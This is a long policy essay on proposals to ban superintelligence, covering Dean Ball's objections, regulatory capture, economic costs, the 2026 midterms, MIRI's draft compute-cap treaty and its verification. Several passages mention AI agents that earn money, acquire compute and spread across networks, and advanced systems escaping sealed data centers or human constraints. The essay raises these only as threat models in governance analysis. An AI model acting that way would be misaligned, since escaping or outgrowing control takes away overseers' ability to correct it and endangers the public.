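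A federal bill called GAAIA would go further. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that the government would license the auditors, as in Ball's own scheme for private certification, but developers would have to hire one. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophic risks are good enough, while auditors in Illinois check only whether a company follows its own rules.

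Ball announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he still expected recursive self-improvement to bring steady progress rather than a sudden jump, but said he would "measure twice and cut once". He was interested in having the Federal Trade Commission assure AI companies that it would not treat a narrow agreement to slow down as an illegal cartel. He also thought companies would increasingly make their most important decisions before releasing a model, and rules that apply only on release don't cover those decisions. This is a problem for his 2025 preference for letting courts deal with the first harms.

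By September he sounded more worried. Axios describes an essay in which he imagined "self-sovereign" AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. "A genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act," he wrote. This doesn't strictly contradict the 0.01% he gave Tegmark, which covered only a takeover with mass deaths, but urging action is quite different from waiting for the first lawsuits. Asked about a policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, he told Axios, "My preferred policy is to have one. Right now we don't have one." He added that OpenAI was not alone in this.

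Some preparations would be useful with or without a ban. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that RAND, a policy research organization, advises the United States to keep its options open on the way to superintelligence. RAND's suggestions include tracking who has large amounts of computing power, developing technology to verify agreements, training expert regulators and writing "break-glass" plans for a crisis. A ban would need all of these, and so would most of the milder policies that Ball might support.

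People who disagree about a ban could therefore work together for some time. Their cooperation would end if an auditor reported that a company was about to build a superintelligence and had no means of controlling it. Somebody would then need the power to stop the company, but under GAAIA's text, as Transformer describes it, the company could ignore the auditor and carry on.

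## Who would gain power and who would pay under a ban

To stop a company from building superintelligence, a government would need powers that it could also use for other purposes. Ball made this worry central to his case against AI regulation in 2024, more than a year before the Statement on Superintelligence appeared. He writes about the *political economy* of a rule, meaning how interest groups, officials and money change it once it exists. His objection would matter even if superintelligence were as dangerous as Tegmark thinks, because a misused ban could leave people less free without making them safer.

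### How a safety agency could end up protecting jobs

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, or groups that want protection from change. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an airline in the United States, fits his account. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled domestic service and granted none.

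Ball worries more about threatened professions. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, he uses California's SB 1047 as his model and asks readers to imagine working for a new agency that polices catastrophic risks from AI. His story goes roughly like this:

1. No catastrophe happens, so the staff have little to do and want to prove their worth.
2. Parents start teaching their children at home with AI, or choose cheaper private schools that use it. Public schools lose pupils and lay off staff.
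3. Teachers' unions, which are powerful in most states, complain to legislators. The children are using the same general models that the agency oversees.
4. The legislators control the agency's budget and ask it to help. It has no authority over schools, but it can reread a company's safety paperwork, find the assurances inadequate, and demand records or go to court.
5. The grateful legislators give the agency more staff and wider powers.

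The events in this story could happen without anyone being corrupt. Ball says readers can replace the teachers with doctors, lawyers or any other group with political influence.

In the debate that Shapira hosted, Ball imagined a board with union representatives that had to decide whether a new model might eliminate jobs. He thought such a board could block a useful model. He had seen a prediction that AI would eliminate 5 million jobs in ten years, and he considered that optimistic. The prediction amounts to about 42,000 jobs a month, whereas American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Tegmark agreed that the danger was real.

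Ball fears that approval rules for AI would lock in old assumptions, as he says drug trials have. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody knows how future models will pick up new skills on the job. They might read much longer inputs or change their own weights as they work. A law that required a single inspection at the end of training would suit the first method but fail badly with the second. By the time models learned the second way, auditors and lawyers would be making a living from the inspections and would have a reason to defend them.

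### Whether the capture argument applies to a ban

Regulatory capture is a much bigger problem for a permit system than for a simple prohibition. A teachers' union gains little from controlling the people who enforce a ban, because a superintelligence that nobody may build can't take teachers' jobs. But the Sanders and Casar bill would also create a department that decides which less powerful systems companies may build and sell, and every decision would affect somebody's income. The bill's ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence would give officials even more discretion.

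Tegmark's answer is to start with a single safety requirement. A later Congress could add more, but the law could at least bar the agency from considering employment and let companies sue if it did. Legislators who wanted to protect a profession would then have to vote for that openly.

Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025, with support from the state's association of social workers. This shows that Ball is right about what threatened professions want, but also that they can get it without an AI agency. One reader of Ball's essay replied that a small agency might prevent something worse, because if a scandal happens when no agency exists, politicians will panic and write a broader law.

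A ban could also protect the leading AI companies. They would have to give up the superintelligence they are competing to build, but the company with the best legal model would no longer have to fear that a newcomer would build a far better one. Permits would also take a larger share of small companies' revenue. If an application costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while a company with $10 million spends half.

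### From safety research to a state monopoly

Ball made his other argument about power in October 2025, when he opposed the Statement. He argued that nobody can show superintelligence is safe without building it, so a conditional ban needs an authorized builder. He expects this to create a monopoly, "perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind". A government with its own superintelligence would also have police and armies, so nobody could easily remove it from power.

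Only some safety research requires building the banned system. Researchers can test ways of monitoring AI on existing models, and can study in small models how training produces deception. Failure on a weak system is good reason to distrust a method on a strong one, but success doesn't show that the method will keep working. Nuclear weapons scientists have faced a similar limit. The United States stopped explosive tests in 1992 and has since relied on computer simulations and smaller experiments. But it already had data from more than 1,000 explosions, and nobody has comparable data on superintelligence.

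A conditional ban could therefore begin without an authorized builder and might not need one for years. But supporters who want the ban to end one day still need to answer Ball's question about who would build the first superintelligence.

The builder doesn't have to be a single government body. In the October 2025 exchange recorded by thezvi, a participant called Simeon replied that societies ban unsafe technologies without centralizing power, and that other arrangements could be as safe with far less concentration than Ball assumed. Smallpox research is one precedent. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially keep the virus, and the World Health Organization oversees their work with it. This arrangement closely resembles Ball's cartel, but it hasn't given anyone tyrannical power. However, superintelligence would help whoever controlled it run a country in a way that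 smallpox doesn't.

Sharing the work among several laboratories would limit the power of each but raise the chance of an accident. If each of five laboratories had a 2% chance of losing control, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 10%. A better compromise might be a single site run by several governments, each able to stop the work. That would prevent one country from seizing the system, but it would not prevent all the governments from conspiring against everyone else.

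A permanent ban would remove the need to choose an authorized builder, but someone could still build superintelligence in secret. Officials who enforced the ban would know where the large computers were and could be tempted to use them. The ban would also give up whatever good a safe superintelligence could do, which is a large sacrifice to make just to avoid choosing a builder.

### Whether a monopoly would be worse than a race

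A race among companies could also end in a monopoly held by a company that nobody elected. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that a handful of companies increasingly control the chips and data that AI needs, and that each new user helps the leaders pull further ahead. Ball shares part of this concern. He told 80,000 Hours that an OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us", and compared it to South Korea's chaebols, the family-owned conglomerates that dominate the country's economy.

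His preferred protection has been open models, whose weights anyone can download, because they spread the technology among many people. He also admitted that open models might be terrible. If superintelligence is hard to control, publishing its weights would be about the worst thing a developer could do, since nobody could recall the copies. The policy that best limits companies' power could therefore make an accident much more likely.

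Ball told Shapira that he fears tyranny more than losing an AI race to China. He imagines something like the Middle Ages, with a few rulers who control the tools of violence, a middle class that lives off legal privileges, and a large underclass with hardly any say over their lives. He thinks licensing would make this much likelier. This seems plausible because a license is a legal privilege, and its holders would fight to keep it. But he also told 80,000 Hours that a similar future could result from AI doing most mental work, without any ban. His fear is therefore as much a reason to worry about having no ban as it is to design one carefully.

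Whether a monopoly is worse than a race depends mostly on whether anyone can control superintelligence. If nobody can, it hardly matters who owns it, and a single builder at least has no domestic rival to hurry it. If people can control it, several owners could restrain one another, while a lone owner could rule everyone else. So it makes sense that Ball, who thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely, fears the monopoly, while Tegmark, who thinks an unregulated race would likely end in loss of control, fears the race.

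### How much power the ban itself would add

Stopping everyone from building superintelligence gives a government much less power than building it does. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this difference in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, an online supplement to their book. They argue that governments already forbid many things, including chemical weapons, so one more banned technology would be "a drop in the bucket". They also note that nuclear arms treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism. They want governments to give up building superintelligence too, so they aren't asking for a state monopoly.

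Yudkowsky and Soares are persuasive about the first years of a ban. Developing the most advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, so officials could monitor data centers and leave people's laptops alone. But they concede that ordinary laptops might be enough for meaningful AI development in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving, so they would prevent those improvements too. That restricts much more than a ban on one product would, because an algorithm is an idea that a student can work out and publish. American law already treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret even if a private citizen discovers it, but a similar rule for AI algorithms would cover far more people, because many more people write computer programs than design bombs.

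Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty they drafted for MIRI carries some risk of authoritarian rule, but they judge this risk smaller than that of continuing on the present course. Their judgment depends heavily on how dangerous they think AI is, and someone who shared Ball's estimate of that danger could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

The Cato Institute's fear that officials would punish companies they dislike is easier to check against experience. If Ball's account of 2026 is right, the Trump administration was already restricting models under requirements that nobody could state. Published tests and appeals to a court would reduce this kind of abuse. A rule barring the agency that enforces the ban from running its own AI research would also help, because the people with the power to close a laboratory couldn't then take over its work.

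### What investors and the economy would lose

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026) attributes the upward revision of that figure partly to business investment in AI. A law that stopped much of this investment could slow growth well beyond the AI industry.

Share prices are already sensitive to AI politics. On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months…* (November 2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), reported that investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction. The fall doesn't show what a ban would cost, but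 it suggests that shareholders would react to one.

Economists commonly estimate that people spend about three cents less a year for every dollar of share wealth they lose. If a ban reduced the value of American shares by $10 trillion, spending would therefore fall by about $300 billion a year, or roughly 1% of the US economy, in addition to the lost investment. The richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, so they would bear most of the loss in share value. Others would lose through their pensions or their jobs.

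Even a $10 trillion loss could be worth accepting. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it evaluates safety measures. By that standard, $10 trillion is worth spending to save about 770,000 lives. A ban would save that many American lives on average if it lowered the risk of all 340 million Americans dying by about 0.23 percentage points. Halving a 10% risk would therefore be worth more than 20 times the ban's cost, but eliminating a 0.01% risk would not be worth the money.

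The loss would depend on what stayed legal. Under a narrow ban, companies could keep selling present models and running them in their data centers, so investors would lose only what they had paid for the hope of superintelligence. Nobody knows how much of today's share prices reflects that hope. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would cost more, because it would also stop work on the larger models that companies sell now. Waiting makes any ban more expensive, since companies borrow and build more each year, expecting that nobody will stop them.

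### Who supports a ban and what they want from it

Critics had often dismissed fears of superintelligence as fringe, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* cited the Statement's range of signers as evidence that opinion was changing. But the signers want different things, which could divide them once Congress starts to bargain. A state-run laboratory might satisfy an official who mainly fears that a company or a foreign power will get superintelligence first, but not a religious leader who thinks nobody should build a machine to rule over people.

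National-security officials are also likely to be on both sides. Tegmark expects more of them to see superintelligence as a threat. He imagines one hearing Amodei describe future AI as a "country of geniuses" in a data center and deciding to put that country on the watch list. Ball told Tegmark that slowing down while others don't would be a big disadvantage, but his experience in government suggests that the disadvantage wouldn't be immediate. He told 80,000 Hours that the armed forces have trouble using even current AI, and that connecting all their equipment could take 15 to 20 years. They would still have plenty of AI to adopt under a ban on superintelligence.

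Workers could gain from a ban, but perhaps less than they hope, because AI at the level of a skilled professional would stay legal. Some would lose work. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) covers a panel where Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, said that parts of the country want the economic development that data centers bring. He had also met young union members in Michigan who feared that AI would ruin the careers they were just starting. When asked what policymakers could do for these workers, he said policymakers didn't yet have a robust set of answers.

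### AI money and votes in the 2026 midterms

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that 26% of voters feel positive about AI and 46% feel negative. The midterms tested whether that dislike affects elections and whether the industry's money can overcome it.

The AI industry's opponents had substantial money to spend. Super PACs may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the total for crypto and AI super PACs at $250 million, about $170 million of it from crypto. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million from groups focused on AI: $27.9 million from the side that favors light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules or less power for the industry.

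| Group | Main supporters | General-election record |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Lost all three competitive races that Gage counts |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave its nonprofit arm $40 million | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

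Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and the losses of Public First's own Republican candidates suggest that groups did well because they backed Democrats, whatever they thought about AI. The last two groups in the table claim 11 victories, but both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they defeated ten people, nine of them Republicans. Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave.

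Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost had records favorable to AI. This doesn't show that supporting AI hurt them, because the article doesn't compare them with the Republicans who kept their seats, who may have had equally favorable records.

Most voters seem to have cared about AI, but few voted mainly because of it. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, while the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Buchanan was looking for the main reason for a vote, while NBC's question let people count several.

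Local votes on data centers gave a clearer result, with the side opposing development winning 40 of 41 contests. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told the panel that Republican and Democratic areas voted similarly. According to Mills, voters worried about electricity bills, water and the environment, and some people in focus groups called the buildings "soulless". None of these complaints is about superintelligence, but the votes could slow AI more than many laws aimed at it. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary local bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Such bans would hold back ordinary AI services along with dangerous research, and companies could build elsewhere.

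Hashim doesn't think AI decided many votes, but he expects the new Congress to pass a strong law, possibly with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, though he doesn't predict a ban. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so if Democrats won the 56 seats he thought they might win, they would need only four Republican votes, plus President Trump's signature. Public First wants binding rules for leading AI companies, and the groups that went undefeated object mainly to who controls AI, so supporters of a ban can't simply count these victories as their own.

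### A plan to use anger over lost jobs

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred propose using unemployment to win the mass support that a ban lacks. They offer this as an alternative to a suggestion by three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, that preventing small AI accidents might be a mistake because accidents could frighten the public into supporting a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let accidents happen for this purpose. They add that companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable fault, while a large one might come too late.

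Sterri and Skjelbred's plan depends on AI replacing many workers quickly. Workers who are replaced gradually find other jobs or blame themselves for lacking the right skills, but if many are replaced at once, they may see a common cause and organize. The two therefore consider supporting faster automation at first and opposing measures that would reduce the hardship, such as a universal basic income. Once workers were angry enough, unions in many countries would demand a freeze on advanced AI, which would also protect humanity from extinction.

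Sterri and Skjelbred admit that their plan has serious problems. Mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, raise the risk of war, and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. Angry workers might also demand an end to the safety research that could one day make a ban unnecessary. And campaigners who helped to speed up automation could hardly lead a revolt against it. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that some people in the AI safety movement could speed up automation while others lead the revolt, but they recognize that this might fail if the public found out about the plan, which they have described in a public journal.

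Their ethical defense is weak too. They argue that society generally lets companies replace workers with machines, largely because automation makes almost everyone richer in the long run. But campaigners who follow this plan would want the workers to suffer and would then try to stop the technology before the long-run benefits arrived. Their only justification for the harm would be the lower risk of extinction, and the workers would never have agreed to be harmed.

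The job losses could also easily come too late. Sterri and Skjelbred expect them to come before the extreme danger, because AI companies need to sell products to keep their investors. But Anthropic and OpenAI already have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, so a dangerous system could exist before it has put anyone out of work.

If the plan worked, it would produce a law much like the one Ball predicted in 2024. Unions would want to ban the AI that takes their members' jobs, which is far less capable than superintelligence, so the country would give up many more of AI's benefits than a narrow ban on superintelligence requires. Campaigners could ask for a narrow ban and also support help for displaced workers. Sterri and Skjelbred would expect that help to reduce the anger, but a union would at least have a reason to trust the campaigners.

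## How an international ban would be enforced

A national law can stop only the companies that one government controls. A worldwide ban would need a treaty, and countries that distrust each other would need ways to catch cheating. The most detailed proposal, a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI, would mainly control the specialized chips used to train AI, and would also restrict research.

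### The draft agreement

The United States and China would run the agreement as the only initial members of its Executive Council, which would set policy, approve surprise inspections and oversee a technical staff. Either country could block any decision. Other countries could join, but the council could amend the rules without their consent. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers, and that a small council can act quickly. Many governments would resent this arrangement, but the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also gives five countries a privileged position and has 191 members.

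The central limits apply to training compute:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who may examine the code and data.
- Below 10²² operations, nobody needs permission.
- A model that predates the agreement may receive at most 10²³ operations of further training.

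Counting operations also means that inspectors never have to judge how intelligent a system is. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction, but it treats any unauthorized work above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

Many models already exceed the upper limit. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, while Llama 3.1 took 38 times the limit. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025. People could keep using them, since the weights of many are already public, but companies would need a special exemption to train another model on that scale. The limit is low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute.

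To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a registered site. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models, while inspectors watched with cameras and power meters. Inspectors could also require that chips be connected by slow cables, which are adequate for running a finished model but not for large-scale training. Other inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a registered site.

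Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters. Inspectors would be watching those with more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the smallest could take two years. (The treaty text gives countries only 120 days to register everything, so one of the two timetables would have to change.)

Scher and colleagues admit that such a ban would have major drawbacks. Countries would give up the benefits of better general AI, possibly for decades, and the United States would give up its lead in AI. Inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets. Shareholders would lose money, and governments could misuse their new powers. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable.

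### How far 16 chips would get

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. During training, chips typically manage about half their top speed at best, so 16 of them would perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ a second. At that rate:

10²² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks

10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 125 million seconds, or about four years

Scher and colleagues estimate shorter times, about one week for a small model and two years for the banned scale, because they assume a less precise number format in which the chips work twice as fast. On either assumption, someone with an unregistered cluster could easily train a small model but would need years to reach the banned scale.

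Better algorithms would quickly erode that margin. If the compute needed for a given level of ability went on falling at the rate that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, to about a third each year, this is how long 16 chips would need to match a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today:

| Years of further progress | Operations needed | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months |
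| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 8 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 6 days |

By the fifth year, the developer would not even have to report the work. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

### Restricting research

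The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It also bans work on better AI chips and on training a model across scattered sites. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. In monitored training, developers could use only methods from an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique would be a sign of secret research.

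Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and any of them might have the next important idea.

One precedent cited for a research ban is American export control of cryptography, which lasted until 1996, but it supports the skeptics' case more. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. Supporters later exported the code legally by printing it as a book. Nuclear secrets have been easier to contain, partly because a stolen bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium. An algorithm is similarly of limited use to someone without chips, so a research ban could be worth having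 even if some research leaked. If the ban slowed improvement in algorithms' efficiency from threefold to 1.5-fold each year, work that takes 10²⁴ operations today would stay above the reporting limit for about 11 years instead of four.

A ban would be harder to enforce on AI models that can do research themselves. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, they judged that existing models could not contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors only had to tell training from ordinary use. They warned that controlling what finished models do would be more invasive and might be impossible. Since then, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude has come to lead about a quarter of the company's AI research. Under the draft, Anthropic could keep running the same models, and inspectors would have to find out whether one was repairing a bank's software or designing a better training method.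 Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

In the version they published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still say the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. That is now doubtful, and a treaty signed in 2027 would also need rules about what existing models may be used to work on.

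### Other plans

Proposals like this go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that would have stopped AI development above a fixed amount of compute. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from his campaign group ControlAI, would forbid superintelligence for 20 years and concentrate the most advanced permitted research in an international laboratory. The laboratory answers Ball's question about who would do the research, but it is close to the government cartel he fears.

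The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposes a milder treaty in *New AI safety treaty paper out*. Countries would agree now to pause later if their AI safety institutes found the risk had become unacceptable. This would be much less burdensome at first, but it depends on the institutes recognizing the danger in time. Governments would also need to track chips in advance, because they could not find every computing cluster on the day they decided to pause.

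In July 2026, the AI Futures Project released its own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes itself as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its six authors, including Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, want to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centers that both countries could audit. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop.

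Unlike MIRI's draft, Plan A would let companies keep training stronger models, under a ceiling that the two countries raised together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as capable as the most brilliant people. They would keep these systems in sealed data centers and use them to work on alignment and other problems.

Hidden chips would threaten MIRI's draft more than Plan A. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. For every ten million chips in the world, 150,000 would remain untraced, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in under four hours. Under MIRI's draft, a government with those chips could soon overtake everyone who obeyed the rules. Under Plan A, legal models would keep improving on the traced chips, so a secret project would start far behind and, by the group's calculation, need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

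But Plan A achieves this by building AI as good as the best human researchers, which MIRI's draft is meant to prevent. If those systems escaped their data centers in 2035, the audits would not help. Someone who doubts that people can control such AI should prefer MIRI's draft, while someone more worried about cheating has reason to prefer Plan A.

### Whether China would build it anyway

If only the United States stopped, China could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that China would need six months to catch up, and nobody knows how much longer it would then need to build superintelligence. Its progress might slow at that point, because it would no longer have a leader whose published methods it could copy and whose products it could learn from. But six months is still short compared with the 17 months or more that safety research alone took in Gan's model. Scher and colleagues think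 that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before a third country caught up, which is why they want every country to join.

China has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. A training run that took a month in Tennessee would take more than a year in Inner Mongolia. Chinese companies have made up some of the difference by renting chips abroad, which the United States began to restrict in November. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases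 to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

Alexander argues that China has reason to agree to a ban because it shares American fears about AI and is losing the race, so it would gain from an enforced tie. Tegmark points out that the Communist Party does not want to lose power to a machine, which gives China another reason to agree.

Yet MIRI's draft agreement would favor the United States. It would ban research on better AI chips and on how to make them, which would stop Chinese manufacturers from catching up with Taiwan's. If the agreement collapsed, the United States would restart with more computing power. Chinese leaders who expect to lose the race soon might still accept those terms, but leaders who think they will catch up in ten years would do better to wait.

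Chinese officials now discuss the danger openly. In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, and a country that is behind would benefit from slowing the leading country whether or not it feared extinction. Still, the essay makes it harder to claim that China's leadership has never considered the risk.

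### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The American government may be at least as reluctant as the Chinese one. When Xi visited the White House on September 24, he urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI, which Xi had agreed to use, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), so the dialogue's name does not mean that they are negotiating a ban.

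Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, though without going into a definition, and the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

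No written statement after the talks mentioned that military agreement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI…*, November 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting.

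None of this limits what anyone may build. Scher and colleagues describe a gradual route to their treaty that begins with joint declarations, shared monitoring and research on verification. The countries would then set up secure channels and tell each other about large training runs before negotiating limits. The incident channel is a small step along this route. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement on automated AI research. This would be useful even if the two countries never agreed to a ban, because they would learn whether one could work.

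### What made earlier treaties checkable

Arms control has worked best when the weapons were big, rare and slow to make.

| Agreement | What other countries could check | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships, which take years to build in visible shipyards | Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear material and the plants that process it | Iraq hid a weapons program; North Korea left and built a bomb |
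| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Almost nothing, because it has no routine inspections | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret program |
| START I, 1991, and New START, 2010 | Missiles, bombers and submarines | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and New START expired in 2026 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Declared stockpiles and factories | Syria joined in 2013 but used sarin again in 2017 |

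Advanced chips resemble nuclear material in some important ways. Very few companies can make them. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much power. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small city.

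International inspectors already do work comparable to monitoring a ban on superintelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

Uranium gives off radiation, and enrichment plants leave traces that inspectors can find years later, but a chip leaves no such evidence of what it computed. A finished model is a file, which a spy could carry out on a portable drive. In these respects AI is more like biology than nuclear technology, because in biology the same equipment makes vaccines and weapons, and a small sample can be grown into a large stock. The START treaties are a good precedent for counting chips, but a poor one for controlling algorithms and copies of models. AI chips typically last only a few years, which helps inspectors because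 a hidden stock would lose its value unless somebody kept replacing it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention exposes a weakness in MIRI's draft. Under the convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues modeled their inspections on this system but require the whole council to approve each one, so China and the United States could both veto inspections of their own sites. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors, and it would get up to 24 hours to let them in. That is too short to move a data center but long enough to delete records. (No country has ever used the convention's own procedure, so even a strong right to inspect may go unused.)

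Removing the veto might keep countries from signing the agreement. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs under the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority and denied every country a veto over punishment for violations. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The Americans also wanted controls in place before they disarmed, but the Soviets wanted them to disarm first. A country with most of the world's AI chips could easily have the same argument with its rival.

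Even perfect inspections cannot ensure that a country stays in a treaty. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring under Plan A can reveal a violation but does not give a government a reason to keep accepting the deal as its leaders and relative power change. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran supports his argument. The United States left it in 2018 even though inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

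Alexander concludes from that deal and the end of New START that an AI agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, because it probably won't survive much longer. That would be a problem for MIRI's draft, which might need to last for decades.

### Hidden chips and scattered ones

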